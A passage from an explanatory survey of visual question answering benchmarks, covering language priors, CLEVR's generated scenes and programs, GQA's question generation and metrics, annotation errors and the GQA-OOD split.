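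Luck does not explain the whole result, though. Judging by the same published scores, number questions make up about 13% of the set, and yes/no and number questions together make up about 51%. Even if lucky guesses removed all of these, at least 20 of the 71 percentage points must come from the remaining questions, such as those about colours, objects and places. So for about two-fifths of the remaining questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. Some of these will also be lucky guesses, since a question with ten plausible colours has a 94% chance of being removed if 27 models guess at random. But the answers are far from equally likely, and this unevenness is called a language prior.

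Other researchers have used similar rules, which inflate the results in the same way. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters answered each question ten times without the image. It was right at least once on 33.4% of the questions about images, and right all ten times on 1.0%. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 4,751 questions and found that for 46.1% of them, at least one model answered without the image. The questions came from ten sources, including chest X-rays and scanned documents, and more than half were yes/no or multiple-choice. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) applied the any-model rule to exam-style and medical tests in *Mirage*, and they warn that the result depends on which models are used.

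### What removing the questions changes

When a question can be answered without the image, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the image. A model that says a toilet is white may have used the image or relied on the fact that most toilets are white. That is a good reason to remove such questions from a test of vision.

Removing the questions that models can answer without the image also skews the test towards unusual answers. If most models guess "white" for the colour of a toilet, the toilets left in the test will mostly be other colours. A model could then score higher by avoiding the obvious answer, much as Teney and colleagues showed for VQA-CP. This selection partly explains the lower scores on the filtered questions.

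Joshi and colleagues report that scores on the general questions ranged from 65% to 80% before the clean-up and from 10% to 65% afterwards. Their detailed results suggest that removing the questions answerable without the image contributed little to this change. The table shows the scores, in per cent, of a weak model and a strong one from their list.

| General questions | InternVL2-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gap |
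|---|---|---|---|
| Original datasets | 63.5 | 78.9 | 15.4 |
| After removing blind-solvable and faulty questions | 41.7 | 59.8 | 18.1 |
| After also selecting for item discrimination | 12.7 | 63.7 | 51.0 |

Removing the faulty questions and those that could be answered without the image lowered both models' scores by about 20 points and widened the gap between them by less than three. Most of the spread appeared in the last step, when Joshi and colleagues picked the questions on which strong and weak models differed most. Because that step selects for a wide gap, the gap is weak evidence that priors had masked large differences in visual ability.

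### Image-free scores for single models

The difference between one model's scores with and without the image is less sensitive to luck, and does not grow when researchers add more models. Joshi and colleagues calculated it for each ability and found that the image raised scores by an average of 60.2 points for counting and 42.3 for locating objects, but only 14.9 for spatial reasoning and 13.0 for mathematics. A small gain may mean that the models are answering from the text, or that they do badly even with the image. The second explanation seems to fit spatial reasoning, since most of the 27 models scored below 25% on the original spatial questions.

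Current models' scores without the image vary greatly from test to test. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used open-ended questions, and openly available models answered 40% to 69% of the simplest version correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models chose from a list of options on 960 questions. They scored 57% to 94% with the image and 49% to 60% without it, so the image added little for the weakest models. The options probably explain much of the difference between the two tests, because a model can still choose among them without the image.

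## How does CLEVR test reasoning with computer-generated scenes?

Johnson and colleagues used a computer to draw CLEVR's pictures and write its questions, so they could control what each picture showed and how often each answer was correct. Goyal and colleagues could balance VQA v2 only as far as COCO's photographs allowed.

CLEVR stands for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning. The name also refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Johnson and colleagues suspected that VQA models might be getting answers right in a similar way, by relying on language priors.

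Because recognition is easy in CLEVR and everyday knowledge doesn't help, most errors should come from reasoning. The answers are also spread evenly enough that guessing scores poorly. Each question comes with a record of the steps that lead to its answer, so researchers can check which steps are associated with errors.

### The scenes

Every scene has between three and ten objects. Each object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, small or large, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours: grey, red, blue, green, brown, purple, cyan or yellow. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 kinds of object.

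A program chooses the objects and their positions at random, and the 3D graphics software Blender renders the scene with small random changes to the lights and camera. Objects may not intersect, and each must be at least partly visible. The program also keeps a small margin between the centres of any two objects in the picture, so that it is clear which is further left.

Objects can be left of, right of, in front of or behind one another. These words depend on context in ordinary speech, so Johnson and colleagues defined them geometrically. One object is behind another if it is further along the floor in the direction the camera points, even if the two are on opposite sides of the picture.

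Because the program sets the attributes and position of every object, it can supply a complete scene graph for each picture. A researcher can give a model the scene graph instead of the picture to test its reasoning with what Johnson and colleagues call "perfect sight".

### Questions as programs

Each CLEVR question has a functional program, a chain of simple operations that a computer can run on the scene graph to get the answer. The table lists the operations.

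| Function | What it takes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| scene | Nothing | All the objects in the scene |
| filter (by size, colour, material or shape) | A set of objects and a value, such as "red" | The objects in the set that have that value |
| unique | A set containing one object | That object, or an error if the set doesn't contain exactly one |
| relate | An object and a direction | All the objects in that direction from it |
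| same (size, colour, material or shape) | An object | All the other objects that share the attribute |
| and, or | Two sets of objects | The objects in both sets, or in either |
| count, exist | A set of objects | The number of objects, or whether there are any |
| query (size, colour, material or shape) | An object | The value of that attribute |
| equal, less than, greater than | Two values or two numbers | Yes or no |

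Here is an invented scene with five objects. The numbers give each object's position from left to right and its distance from the camera.

| Object | Left to right | Distance from camera |
|---|---|---|
| Small blue metal cube | 5 | 3 |
| Large red rubber sphere | 2 | 4 |
| Large purple metal sphere | 8 | 5 |
| Small green rubber cylinder | 4 | 7 |
| Large yellow metal cylinder | 7 | 1 |

The question is "What color is the cylinder that is behind the sphere that is left of the cube?" As a program, it reads from the inside out:

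```
query_color(unique(filter_shape(cylinder, relate(behind,
  unique(filter_shape(sphere, relate(left,
    unique(filter_shape(cube, scene())))))))))
```

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | scene | All five objects |
| 2 | filter shape: cube | Blue cube |
| 3 | unique | Blue cube, as a single object |
| 4 | relate: left | Red sphere and green cylinder (positions 2 and 4, both less than 5) |
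| 5 | filter shape: sphere | Red sphere |
| 6 | unique | Red sphere, as a single object |
| 7 | relate: behind | Purple sphere and green cylinder (distances 5 and 7, both more than 4) |
| 8 | filter shape: cylinder | Green cylinder |
| 9 | unique | Green cylinder, as a single object |
| 10 | query colour | Green |

The last operation determines the question's type, so this is a question that queries an attribute.

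### Generating the questions

Johnson and colleagues wrote 90 question families. Each family has one program with blanks and an average of four ways to word the question. For example, one family asks how many things of a given colour and material there are. If the generator fills in "red" and leaves the material blank, the question becomes "How many red things are there?" Crowd workers supplied some of the wordings, and the generator swaps in synonyms such as "ball" for "sphere" and "shiny" for "metal".

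A family can have as many as 19 blanks, and most ways of filling them in produce bad questions. A question is ill-posed if one of its descriptions does not match exactly one object. The example question would be ill-posed if the yellow cylinder were also behind the red sphere. A question is degenerate if part of it is unnecessary. If the scene had only one cylinder, "What color is the cylinder?" would be enough.

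Trying every combination would take too long, so the generator uses a depth-first search. It fills in the blanks one at a time, checks the partial question against the scene graph, and backtracks as soon as the partial question cannot lead to a valid one. For example, if the scene has no sphere, it drops every question about things to the right of "the sphere".

The generator also uses rejection sampling, throwing away some valid questions so that each answer in a question family turns up about equally often. This worked less well for counting questions, because a scene with at most ten objects rarely contains many that fit a description.

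Of the 999,968 questions, 853,554 are unique. About 12% of the test questions appear word for word in the training set, but with different pictures, so the answers may differ.

### What the 2016 models could do

Johnson and colleagues trained several standard VQA models on CLEVR and tested people on 5,500 questions, taking the majority answer of three workers on each. *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017) lists the scores by question type, in per cent. The attention model is a version of the Stacked Attention Networks described earlier.

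| Question type | Commonest answer for the type | Question only | Question and image | Attention model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query an attribute | 36.0 | 36.8 | 49.3 | 85.3 | 95.0 |
| Compare attributes | 51.3 | 51.8 | 53.0 | 52.3 | 96.0 |
| Exist | 50.2 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 96.6 |
| Count | 34.6 | 41.7 | 43.7 | 52.2 | 86.7 |
| Compare numbers | 51.0 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 73.5 | 86.5 |
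| All questions | 41.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 | 68.5 | 92.6 |

On attribute questions, the image-free model did no better than chance. It scored about 50% on size and material, which have two options each, 33% on shape, which has three, and 12.5% on colour, which has eight. So the sampling had removed the language priors from these questions.

The image-free model could still exploit patterns in some types of question. It scored 61.1% on "exist" questions and 69.8% on questions that compare two numbers, where guessing would score about 50%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the length of a description helps predict the answer. A scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube", so a longer description makes it more likely that the answer is "no" or that the group described is the smaller of two. On number comparisons, the attention model beat the image-free one by less than four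 percentage points.

Most of the seven points that people lose on CLEVR are probably real mistakes, especially in counting, because a program calculates the correct answers. On the VQA dataset, people also lose points for wording an answer in an unusual way.

The attention model could find one object and read off its colour, but it was close to chance at deciding whether two objects had the same colour. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the models lacked short-term memory, since a comparison requires holding one object's attribute while finding the other's. They had two other results that pointed the same way:

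- The attention model scored 93% on attribute questions with one spatial relation, such as "left of", but 78% on those with one same-attribute relation, such as "the same size as".
- It scored 92% on attribute questions with two spatial relations in a chain, but 74% when the question had two separate branches and asked for the object that satisfied both.

Later experiments weaken this explanation. Santoro and colleagues retrained the attention model with better settings, and its score on attribute comparisons rose from 52.3% to 75.4%. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017), a slightly larger final layer had a similar effect. CLEVR had correctly shown what the trained models couldn't do, but part of their failure came from poor training.

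### Long questions that are easy

Johnson and colleagues found that accuracy on attribute questions had no clear relation to the number of steps in a question's program, because a model can often skip some of them. They therefore measured a question's effective size, the length of the shortest program that can be made by removing steps from the original and still gives the same answer for that picture. Every model made more errors as the effective size grew.

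The invented question has ten steps, but a model that picks the purple sphere instead of the red one will still answer "green", because the green cylinder is behind both. The yellow cylinder is the nearest object to the camera and isn't behind anything, so the question can be reduced to "What color is the cylinder that is behind something?", which has five steps.

Models can also take a shortcut with spatial words. If a question asks about a purple cube in front of a metal sphere, and the only purple cube is in the lower half of the picture, a model can find it without finding the sphere. When Johnson and colleagues left out questions that this shortcut solves, the attention model did much worse on attribute questions. On "exist" questions, none of the models beat a program that always gives the most common answer. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned what the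 spatial words meant.

### New combinations of colour and shape

Johnson and colleagues also made the Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT), which uses two versions of CLEVR to test whether models can handle new combinations of familiar shapes and colours. In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In condition B, the two shapes swap colours. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both conditions.

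A model trained only on condition A has seen cubes and red objects, but never a red cube. The attention model's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% on A to 51% on B. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres stayed about the same, and its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell only from 90% to 81%.

The model's failure is partly understandable because, as Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues point out, training without red cubes doesn't reward a model for learning that "red" refers to a colour and not a shape. But the spheres show that a shape can come in any colour, and a person would probably have no trouble with a red cube.

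### How models solved CLEVR

Within about two years, several models had passed the human score of 92.6%. They approached the problem in different ways.

- Johnson and colleagues used one network to translate the question into a program and a set of small networks, one for each function, to carry it out. The model scored 96.9% when it learned from the correct programs for all 700,000 training questions, and 95.4% when it learned from 18,000 of them.
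- The Relation Network of Santoro and colleagues divides the picture into a grid. A small network looks at every pair of grid cells together with the question, and a final network answers from the sum of the results. It scored 95.5%.
- *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) uses the question to adjust how a network processes the image. For each visual feature, the question determines one number to multiply by and one to add, so it can strengthen a feature, weaken it or switch it off. FiLM scored 97.7%, although it has no component designed for reasoning.
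- The MAC network, which Hudson and Manning (2018) introduced in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, works in 12 steps. At each step, it focuses on some words of the question, finds the matching part of the picture and updates its memory. It scored 98.9%, and most of its remaining errors were counts that were off by one or involved heavily hidden objects.
- *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses one set of networks to turn the picture into a list of objects and another network to turn the question into a program. Ordinary Python code then runs the program on the list. It scored 99.8%.

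The table shows where they overtook people. The scores are in per cent, and those for neural-symbolic VQA come from the validation set.

| Model | All questions | Count | Compare attributes | Correct programs used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 86.7 | 96.0 | – |
| Relation Network | 95.5 | 90.1 | 97.1 | None |
| Program generator and networks | 96.9 | 92.7 | 98.9 | 700,000 |
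| FiLM | 97.7 | 94.3 | 99.1 | None |
| MAC | 98.9 | 97.1 | 99.5 | None |
| Neural-symbolic VQA | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 270 |

### What the neural-symbolic result implies

Yi and colleagues trained the part that processes images on 4,000 labelled CLEVR-style images. They first trained the part that turns questions into programs on 270 correct programs, three from each of the 90 families, and then on whether its programs led to the right answer. The Python code needed no training, because it contains one short routine for each function in CLEVR's list.

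So once a model has listed the objects in a CLEVR picture, it needs only a short program, like the one in the worked example, to answer the question. *Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, likewise reports that module networks, which assemble a small network for each function, can answer CLEVR perfectly if they start from a perfect scene graph. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) still uses this method. Its object detector records each object as a fact that gives its position, material, colour, shape and size, and the system turns the question into steps such as "keep the small ones" and "keep the green ones".

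Johnson and colleagues anticipated this in 2016 and recommended using CLEVR alongside other VQA datasets. They wrote that accuracy on CLEVR is "not an end goal in itself", because a hand-built system with knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well and still fail on real pictures. Neural-symbolic VQA is partly such a system, since Yi and colleagues supplied its list of functions, although its networks learned to read the pictures and questions.

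The model also reached 87.3% on scenes from the video game Minecraft, given 500 correct programs. But this required new training pictures, new questions and a new list of attributes, and most of the errors came from objects that were largely hidden.

CLEVR still tested reasoning in networks that had to learn the steps, which hand-written code carries out without mistakes. Santoro and colleagues trained a version of the Relation Network on exact descriptions of the objects instead of pictures. It scored 96.4%, less than a percentage point above the version trained on pictures, so most of the errors probably came from working out the answer.

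A model could reach the correct answer through incorrect steps. Yi and colleagues found that the program generator of Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues recovered only about half of the true programs after learning from 9,000 of them, and tended to produce long, wrong programs that happened to give the right answer.

### Where the high scorers failed

Models that scored almost perfectly on CLEVR still lost many points on CoGenT. Yi and colleagues compared several of these models, trained only on condition A.

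| Model | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention model | 80.3 | 68.7 |
| Program generator and networks | 96.6 | 73.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 78.8 |
| Neural-symbolic VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 |
| Neural-symbolic VQA, shapes recognised in greyscale | 99.6 | 98.4 |

The model with the best score on A had the worst score on B. Yi and colleagues could find out why because the model keeps its steps separate. Its object-recognition network had learned to infer shape from colour, so it tended to mistake a red cube for a cylinder. When they trained a separate network to recognise shapes from greyscale pictures, the score on B rose to 98.4% without any training on B. The program-running part had worked correctly, and the fault was in perception, which CLEVR's plain shapes were supposed to make easy.

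Fine-tuning the original version on 1,000 pictures from condition B raised its score on B to 98.9% but lowered its score on A to 64.9%, apparently because it had learned the same shortcut in reverse.

Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues' model also did poorly on questions longer than those it was trained on. They trained it only on question families whose programs averaged fewer than 16 steps. It scored 95.9% on short questions and 55.3% on long ones, below the attention model's 64.3%. The programs it wrote for long questions referred to the right objects but left out steps.

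Crowd workers also wrote their own questions about CLEVR pictures, with the same instruction to stump a "smart robot" that the VQA dataset had used. The resulting dataset, CLEVR-Humans, has about 32,000 questions, whose answers all come from CLEVR's list. The questions need no everyday knowledge, but they use words and ideas that CLEVR's own questions don't, such as "What color is the object with a unique shape?" MAC scored 57.4% on them after training on CLEVR alone and 81.5% after further training on CLEVR-Humans questions. FiLM scored 56.6% and 75.9%.

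*CLOSURE* (2019) tests something narrower, whether models can recombine phrases they already know from CLEVR. One question asks whether the object that is the same size as a grey cylinder is the same colour as a small shiny block. Scores of 97% to 99% on CLEVR can suggest that a model will handle any question built from the same parts, and *CLOSURE* tests that assumption.

### Recent vision-language models

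The best specialised models now have nearly identical scores on CLEVR. In *NeSyCoCo* (2024), a neural-symbolic model and an ordinary neural network both score 99.7%.

General vision-language models can also do well on such scenes without special training. *Reason-RFT* (2025) tested Qwen2-VL-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, on CLEVR-Math, which asks how many objects there will be after adding or removing some. The model scored 98.6%, but it scored 42.1% on counting questions from Super-CLEVR, which replaces the plain shapes with vehicles. CLEVR's pictures have been public since 2016, so the model may have seen them in training, but the vehicle scenes are also harder to read.

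Spatial relations still cause errors in much newer models. In *CueClash* (2026), a test of three-dimensional relations between objects, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.0% with the picture and written definitions of the relations, and 50.3% with the text alone. Given the objects' ground positions as numbers instead of the picture, it scored 95.5%, which suggests that reading positions from a picture is harder for it than comparing them.

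Researchers also use CLEVR's software to make new tests. *CVT-Bench* (2026) used it to generate 100 scenes and 5,703 questions about which objects would be to the left or right, in front or behind if the viewer moved. The models could identify the objects, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from misjudging a spatial relation than from mistaking one shape for another.

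## What does GQA add by building questions from real photographs?

GQA applies CLEVR's method to photographs. Software generates the questions from scene graphs, and each question comes with a functional program. Hudson and Manning aimed to fix weaknesses in both CLEVR and VQA v2. CLEVR has so few kinds of object that a model can memorise the combinations. VQA v2 uses real photographs, but its pairs of similar pictures did little to balance the answers to open questions, which ask for something other than yes or no.

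Photographs bring a problem that CLEVR's computer-drawn scenes didn't have. GQA depends on people's descriptions, which leave things out and contain mistakes.

### From photographs to questions

Hudson and Manning started with Visual Genome's scene graphs and paid crowd workers to make about 5,000 more for the hidden test set. In these graphs, each object has a box marking its position and usually one to three attributes.

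The workers had used their own words, so Hudson and Manning first corrected typos, merged synonyms and dropped rare or vague terms, which left 1,740 objects, 620 attributes and 330 relations. They deleted relations that would sound odd in a question, such as "tail attached to giraffe", and added relations that a program could work out from the boxes, such as which of two objects is further left.

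Gaps in the graphs were harder to fix. A graph may list no bag because the photograph contains none or because the worker didn't mention it. Hudson and Manning therefore ran object detectors, set to report even uncertain detections, before treating an object as absent or as the only one of its kind.

Next, a program filled in 524 question patterns from the graphs, 250 written by hand and 274 made by replacing words in the VQA dataset's questions with blanks. The blank for an object can hold a plain name, such as "the apple", or a description, such as "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator". For questions with a negative answer, the program picked a plausible decoy, such as ice cream when asking what a girl is eating if she is eating cake. It skipped questions that contain their own answer ("What color is the red apple?") and questions about relations that often have several right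 answers, such as what is on a table. This produced 22,669,678 questions.

The last step was to make guessing less rewarding. Hudson and Manning grouped the questions by type of answer, such as colour, and then more finely by subject, such as the colour of apples. Within each group, a program discards questions that have common answers. For example, if 70 of 100 questions about apple colour have the answer "red", and the most common answer may outnumber the rest by at most 3 to 2, the program discards 25 of the "red" questions, leaving 45 against 30. It then does the same for the two most common answers together, and so on down the list, while keeping the answers in their original order of frequency.

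GQA smooths the distribution of answers but keeps "red" as the most common answer for apples. Hudson and Manning deliberately kept such tendencies because they regard an educated guess as legitimate when a model has nothing better to go on. The smoothing raised the entropy of the answers by 72%. They then thinned the questions further by type and removed near-duplicates, which left 1.7 million questions. Researchers normally use this balanced set.

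### Counting the steps

"What color is the apple?" has two operations in GQA: select the apple, then query its colour. "What color is the apple on the white table?" has four:

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | select: table | The tables in the picture |
| 2 | filter: white | The white table |
| 3 | relate: on, apple | The apple on that table |
| 4 | query: colour | The apple's colour |

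If the picture contains only one apple, a model can ignore the table and answer in two steps.

Most GQA questions need two or three steps. These counts are not comparable with CLEVR's, because CLEVR splits the work into smaller steps. It has separate operations for listing the scene, filtering by kind of object and checking that exactly one object is left, so the four-step question would have eight steps in CLEVR.

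Hudson and Manning classify 52% of GQA's questions as compositional, compared with 3% in VQA v2, and 51.6% as involving relations, compared with 19.5%. Only 3% require comparisons, and none of the 23 question types requires counting, which was one of the harder tasks in CLEVR. MAC, which scored 98.9% on CLEVR, did especially well on one-step questions, as expected. But it also did better on longer questions, possibly because they contain more clues to the answer.

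### Five measures besides accuracy

Because every question has a program, Hudson and Manning could work out which questions follow logically from others. They used this for the first of five additional measures:

- Consistency takes each question that the model answered correctly and calculates its accuracy on the questions whose answers follow from that one. The score is the average over all these starting questions.
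- Validity is the share of answers of the right kind, such as a colour for a colour question.
- Plausibility is the share of answers that make sense for the subject. An answer passes if it occurs with that subject at least once anywhere in the dataset, so "green" passes for an apple and "purple" fails.
- Distribution compares the overall mix of the model's answers with the mix of correct answers, using the chi-square statistic. A lower score is better.
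- Grounding applies to models that assign weights to parts of the image. It measures how much of the weight falls on the regions that the question or answer refers to.

Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" to "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?" Three other answers follow:

| Question that follows | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the plate to the right of the apple? | Yes | No |
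| Is there a red fruit to the left of the plate? | Yes | Yes |
| What is the white thing to the right of the apple? | Plate | Plate |

The model gets two of the three right, so this starting question contributes 67%. If it also answers "What color is the apple?" correctly and gets both "Is the apple red?" and "Is the apple green?" right, that question contributes 100%. Its consistency over just these two starting questions would be about 83%.

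GQA's consistency score only checks answers to questions related to one the model answered correctly. A model that calls a red apple green in every answer is coherent but gets no credit for it. Consistency therefore measures accuracy on related questions more than freedom from contradiction. A program that always gives the most common answer for each question type scores about 52%, so the scale effectively starts near there.

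### Scores at launch and since

The table shows Hudson and Manning's results from February 2019, in per cent except for distribution. For the human scores, five workers answered each of 4,000 random questions, and the majority answer counted. The workers could type any answer, but the form suggested similar ones from GQA's list, which must have reduced mismatches in wording.

| Measure | Image-free network | MAC | People |
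|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 41.07 | 54.06 | 89.3 |
| Accuracy, open questions | 22.69 | 38.91 | 87.4 |
| Accuracy, questions with two possible answers | 61.90 | 71.23 | 91.2 |
| Consistency | 68.68 | 81.59 | 98.4 |
| Validity | 96.39 | 96.16 | 98.9 |
| Plausibility | 87.30 | 84.48 | 97.2 |
| Distribution (lower is better) | 17.93 | 5.34 | – |
| Grounding | – | 82.24 | – |

The image-free network scored 42.1% according to the abstract and 41.07% in the detailed results. Both figures are only a few points below the 44.26% that a question-only model scored on VQA v2, so the smoothing did not remove the language priors. The image-free network also beat MAC on validity and plausibility. Those measures depend on whether the answer is the sort that fits the question, which a model can learn from text.

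MAC scored 53.8% when given the questions as text and 59.7% when given their programs instead, so about six points of its error came from interpreting the wording rather than from vision.

Hudson and Manning also trained MAC on GQA and tested it on VQA, to see whether generated questions prepare a model for human-written ones. It scored 52.1%, slightly above a simple network trained on VQA (51.6%) but well below MAC trained on VQA (68.3%). MAC trained on VQA scored 39.8% on GQA.

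Scores on GQA rose quickly at first. In July 2019, Hudson and Manning's *Learning by Abstraction* introduced the Neural State Machine, which builds a scene graph from the photograph and moves its attention from object to object along the relations. It scored 63.17%, the best result for a single model not trained on the programs. The top entry in that year's GQA challenge combined several models that were trained on them and scored 73.33%. By October 2021, a single model in *Coarse-to-Fine Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* had scored 72.1% on test-dev, GQA's smaller public test set.

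General vision-language models did not immediately improve on this. *VL-JEPA* (2025) lists GQA test-dev scores for nine of them, mostly from 2023 and 2024, ranging from 33.9% for a version of BLIP-2 to 66.6% for a version of InternVL-Chat. The list includes none of today's largest models, so it doesn't show how well the best current systems would do. Many of the remaining points on GQA may also be impossible to gain for reasons unrelated to ability.

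### Wrong and missing annotations

Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021), in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, checked 600 test-dev questions by hand and found many that were subjective and ambiguous, though Hudson and Manning had described GQA's questions as objective and unambiguous.

| Problem | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym or broader term is also right | 9.1% | The key has "batter" but not "batsman" |
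| Several answers are right | 7.0% | "Which place is it?" could be a road or a street |
| The answer key is wrong | 6.7% | The key says that a white door and a green logo have the same colour |
| The description fits several objects | 5.8% | Two people are standing in front of the cabinets |
| The object is not clearly visible | 4.3% | "Does the marker look narrow?" with no marker in view |
| Singular or plural is also right | 1.0% | The key has "women" but one woman is in the picture |

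If no question has two of these problems, about a third of the questions are affected. A perfect model would not lose all of those marks, because many of the affected questions still have an obvious expected answer, and a yes/no question can be answered correctly by luck. People's score of 89.3% is consistent with this. But a 6.7% rate of wrong answers would account for more than half of the 10.7 points that people lost.

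Some of these questions are easy to remove. Luo and colleagues used the scene graphs to find questions whose description fits several objects, and identified about 2.9% of the training and validation questions. That is half the rate they found by hand in test-dev, probably because this method misses an ambiguous question when the scene graph omits, for example, a second person who fits the description.

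The functional programs contain errors too. *Understanding Knowledge Gaps in Visual Question Answering* (2020) cites a question about "the large pot" whose program leaves out the size. Another generated question asks whether a sofa and a bookcase to the left of a knife are both wooden, and it isn't clear whether the sofa also has to be left of the knife.

*Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives an indication of how much the annotation errors matter. The researchers took validation questions that fit six common templates, changed one element of each so that the answer changed, and had a program work out the new answer from the scene graph. For example, "Is there a fence near the puddle?" became "Is there a wall near the puddle?" Human workers' answers matched the answer key on 76.6% of a sample of the original questions and 72.3%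 of the altered ones. Bitton and colleagues attribute almost all of that drop to mismatches between the scene graphs and the photographs. They suggest that human accuracy on the original questions was so far below 89.3% because questions from these templates may be more ambiguous than average.

The models' accuracy fell much more than people's did on the altered questions. MAC dropped from 64.9% to 51.5%, and LXMERT, a network pretrained on about nine million pairs of images and text, dropped from 83.9% to 67.2%. On one template, which asks whether an object is in a given position relative to another, LXMERT went from 93% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Annotation errors can't explain a drop this large, since the workers faced the same errors. When Bitton and colleagues added about 80,000 altered questions to the training set, LXMERT scored 77.2% on the altered test questions and MAC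 68.4%, so the models could learn much of what they had been missing.

LXMERT, a 2019 model, also scored higher on the original questions (83.9%) than the human workers did (76.6%). It had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same source and had probably learned some of the annotators' habits. It is unlikely that it interpreted the photographs better than people did.

### Only one accepted answer

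GQA has one reference answer per question and gives marks only for an exact match. On the VQA dataset, an answer can earn marks by matching any of ten people's answers.

Luo and colleagues estimated how much exact matching lowers scores by listing up to six acceptable answers for each reference answer, using dictionaries of related words and language models. LXMERT's accuracy rose from 60.06% to 64.55% on GQA, but by only 0.82 points on VQA v2. The lists are somewhat generous, since the one for "batter" also includes "player", so exact matching may lower LXMERT's GQA accuracy by less than 4.5 points.

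As on other datasets, exact matching lowers the scores of models that write freely more than those of models that, like LXMERT, choose from a fixed list. *MMBench* (2023) reports that two early vision-language models, Flamingo and MiniGPT-4, scored 33.6% and 22.4% on GQA. When GPT-3.5 instead rated how close each answer was to the reference on a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 2.75 and 2.74. MiniGPT-4 tended to write whole phrases, such as "leather bag is on right side" where the reference was "right". But GPT-3.5 was a lenient rater, and gave full marks for "woman" where the reference was "girl".

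Another response is to drop the open questions. *From Training-Free to Adaptive* (2024) kept only the 5,677 test questions that offer a choice or ask for yes or no, about half of the total. This solves the matching problem but removes the questions on which models were furthest behind people in 2019. One of the paper's examples of an unfairly rejected answer is also doubtful. The model was asked what an airplane was flying above and answered "beach", which is a different place from the key's answer, "ocean".

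Many researchers tell the model what form its answer should take. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (November 2026), a study of how such models process images, asked for a single lowercase word or short phrase and then required it to match the key exactly. The instruction keeps answers from failing because they are too long, but "batsman" would still be marked wrong if the key used a different word.

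### Rare answers

The balanced set still contains predictable questions because the smoothing kept the answers in their original order of frequency. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced GQA-OOD to measure how much models depend on this predictability. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the usual training examples.

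"Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?" keeps only those of GQA's groups of related questions that have lopsided answers. It divides the entropy of a group's answers by the highest entropy possible for that number of distinct answers, and keeps the group if the result is below 0.9. Within each group, an answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer. Suppose a group has 20 questions about the colour of roses, with the answers red (12), pink (4), white (3) and yellow (1). Its normalised entropy is about 0.77, so the group is kept. The average answer occurs five times, which puts the limit at six, so pink, white and yellow are rare and red is common.

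The test-dev version has 1,733 questions with common answers and 1,063 with rare ones. Models train on GQA's ordinary balanced training set, and the table shows their accuracy in per cent. The second model, which uses detected objects instead of a grid, won the 2017 VQA challenge.

| Model | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| Bottom-up attention | 49.1 | 42.1 |
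| Bottom-up attention with RUBi | 40.8 | 35.7 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 |

LXMERT lost about eight points on the rare answers, much less than the drop on VQA-CP, where the test set reversed the answer priors of the training set. The loss grows as the definition of "rare" narrows. On the validation set, accuracy on the rarest answers was about 30 points below overall accuracy.

RUBi is a training method meant to keep a model from learning language priors. It raised the bottom-up model's score on VQA-CP v2 from 40.1% to 44.2%, but lowered its GQA-OOD scores on both common and rare answers. The two other methods Kervadec and colleagues tried also lowered both scores. This supports Teney and colleagues' argument that such methods had adapted to the way VQA-CP was built.

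Balancing the training data helped mainly on rare answers. Kervadec and colleagues trained one bottom-up model on GQA's balanced set and others on equally large subsets of the unbalanced questions. Overall validation accuracy was nearly the same (60.7% and 59.8%), but on the rarest answers the balanced model scored 24.6% and the others averaged 18.3%.

Kervadec and colleagues also trained a model on the annotated objects instead of the photographs. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was, and they concluded that a model with perfect vision can learn to reason with much less reliance on priors. Annotation errors may account for part of the contrast with models trained on photographs. If a worker recorded a red rose as blue, the question about its colour would have a rare answer. A model given the photograph would answer "red" and be marked wrong, while a model given the annotations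 would answer "blue" and be marked right.

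## Do these tests ask for reasoning, or for recognition and everyday knowledge?

Language priors let a model score points without using the image. Critics of the VQA dataset also argue that a model which does use the image can score well without much reasoning. Their argument has four steps:

1. People can answer most of the questions after one look at the picture, by naming an object, a colour, a number or an activity.
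2. When a question needs anything more, it is usually knowledge that a child has.
3. A model can therefore score well by recognising things and knowing common facts about them.
4. So a high score is good evidence of recognition and everyday knowledge, and weak evidence of reasoning.

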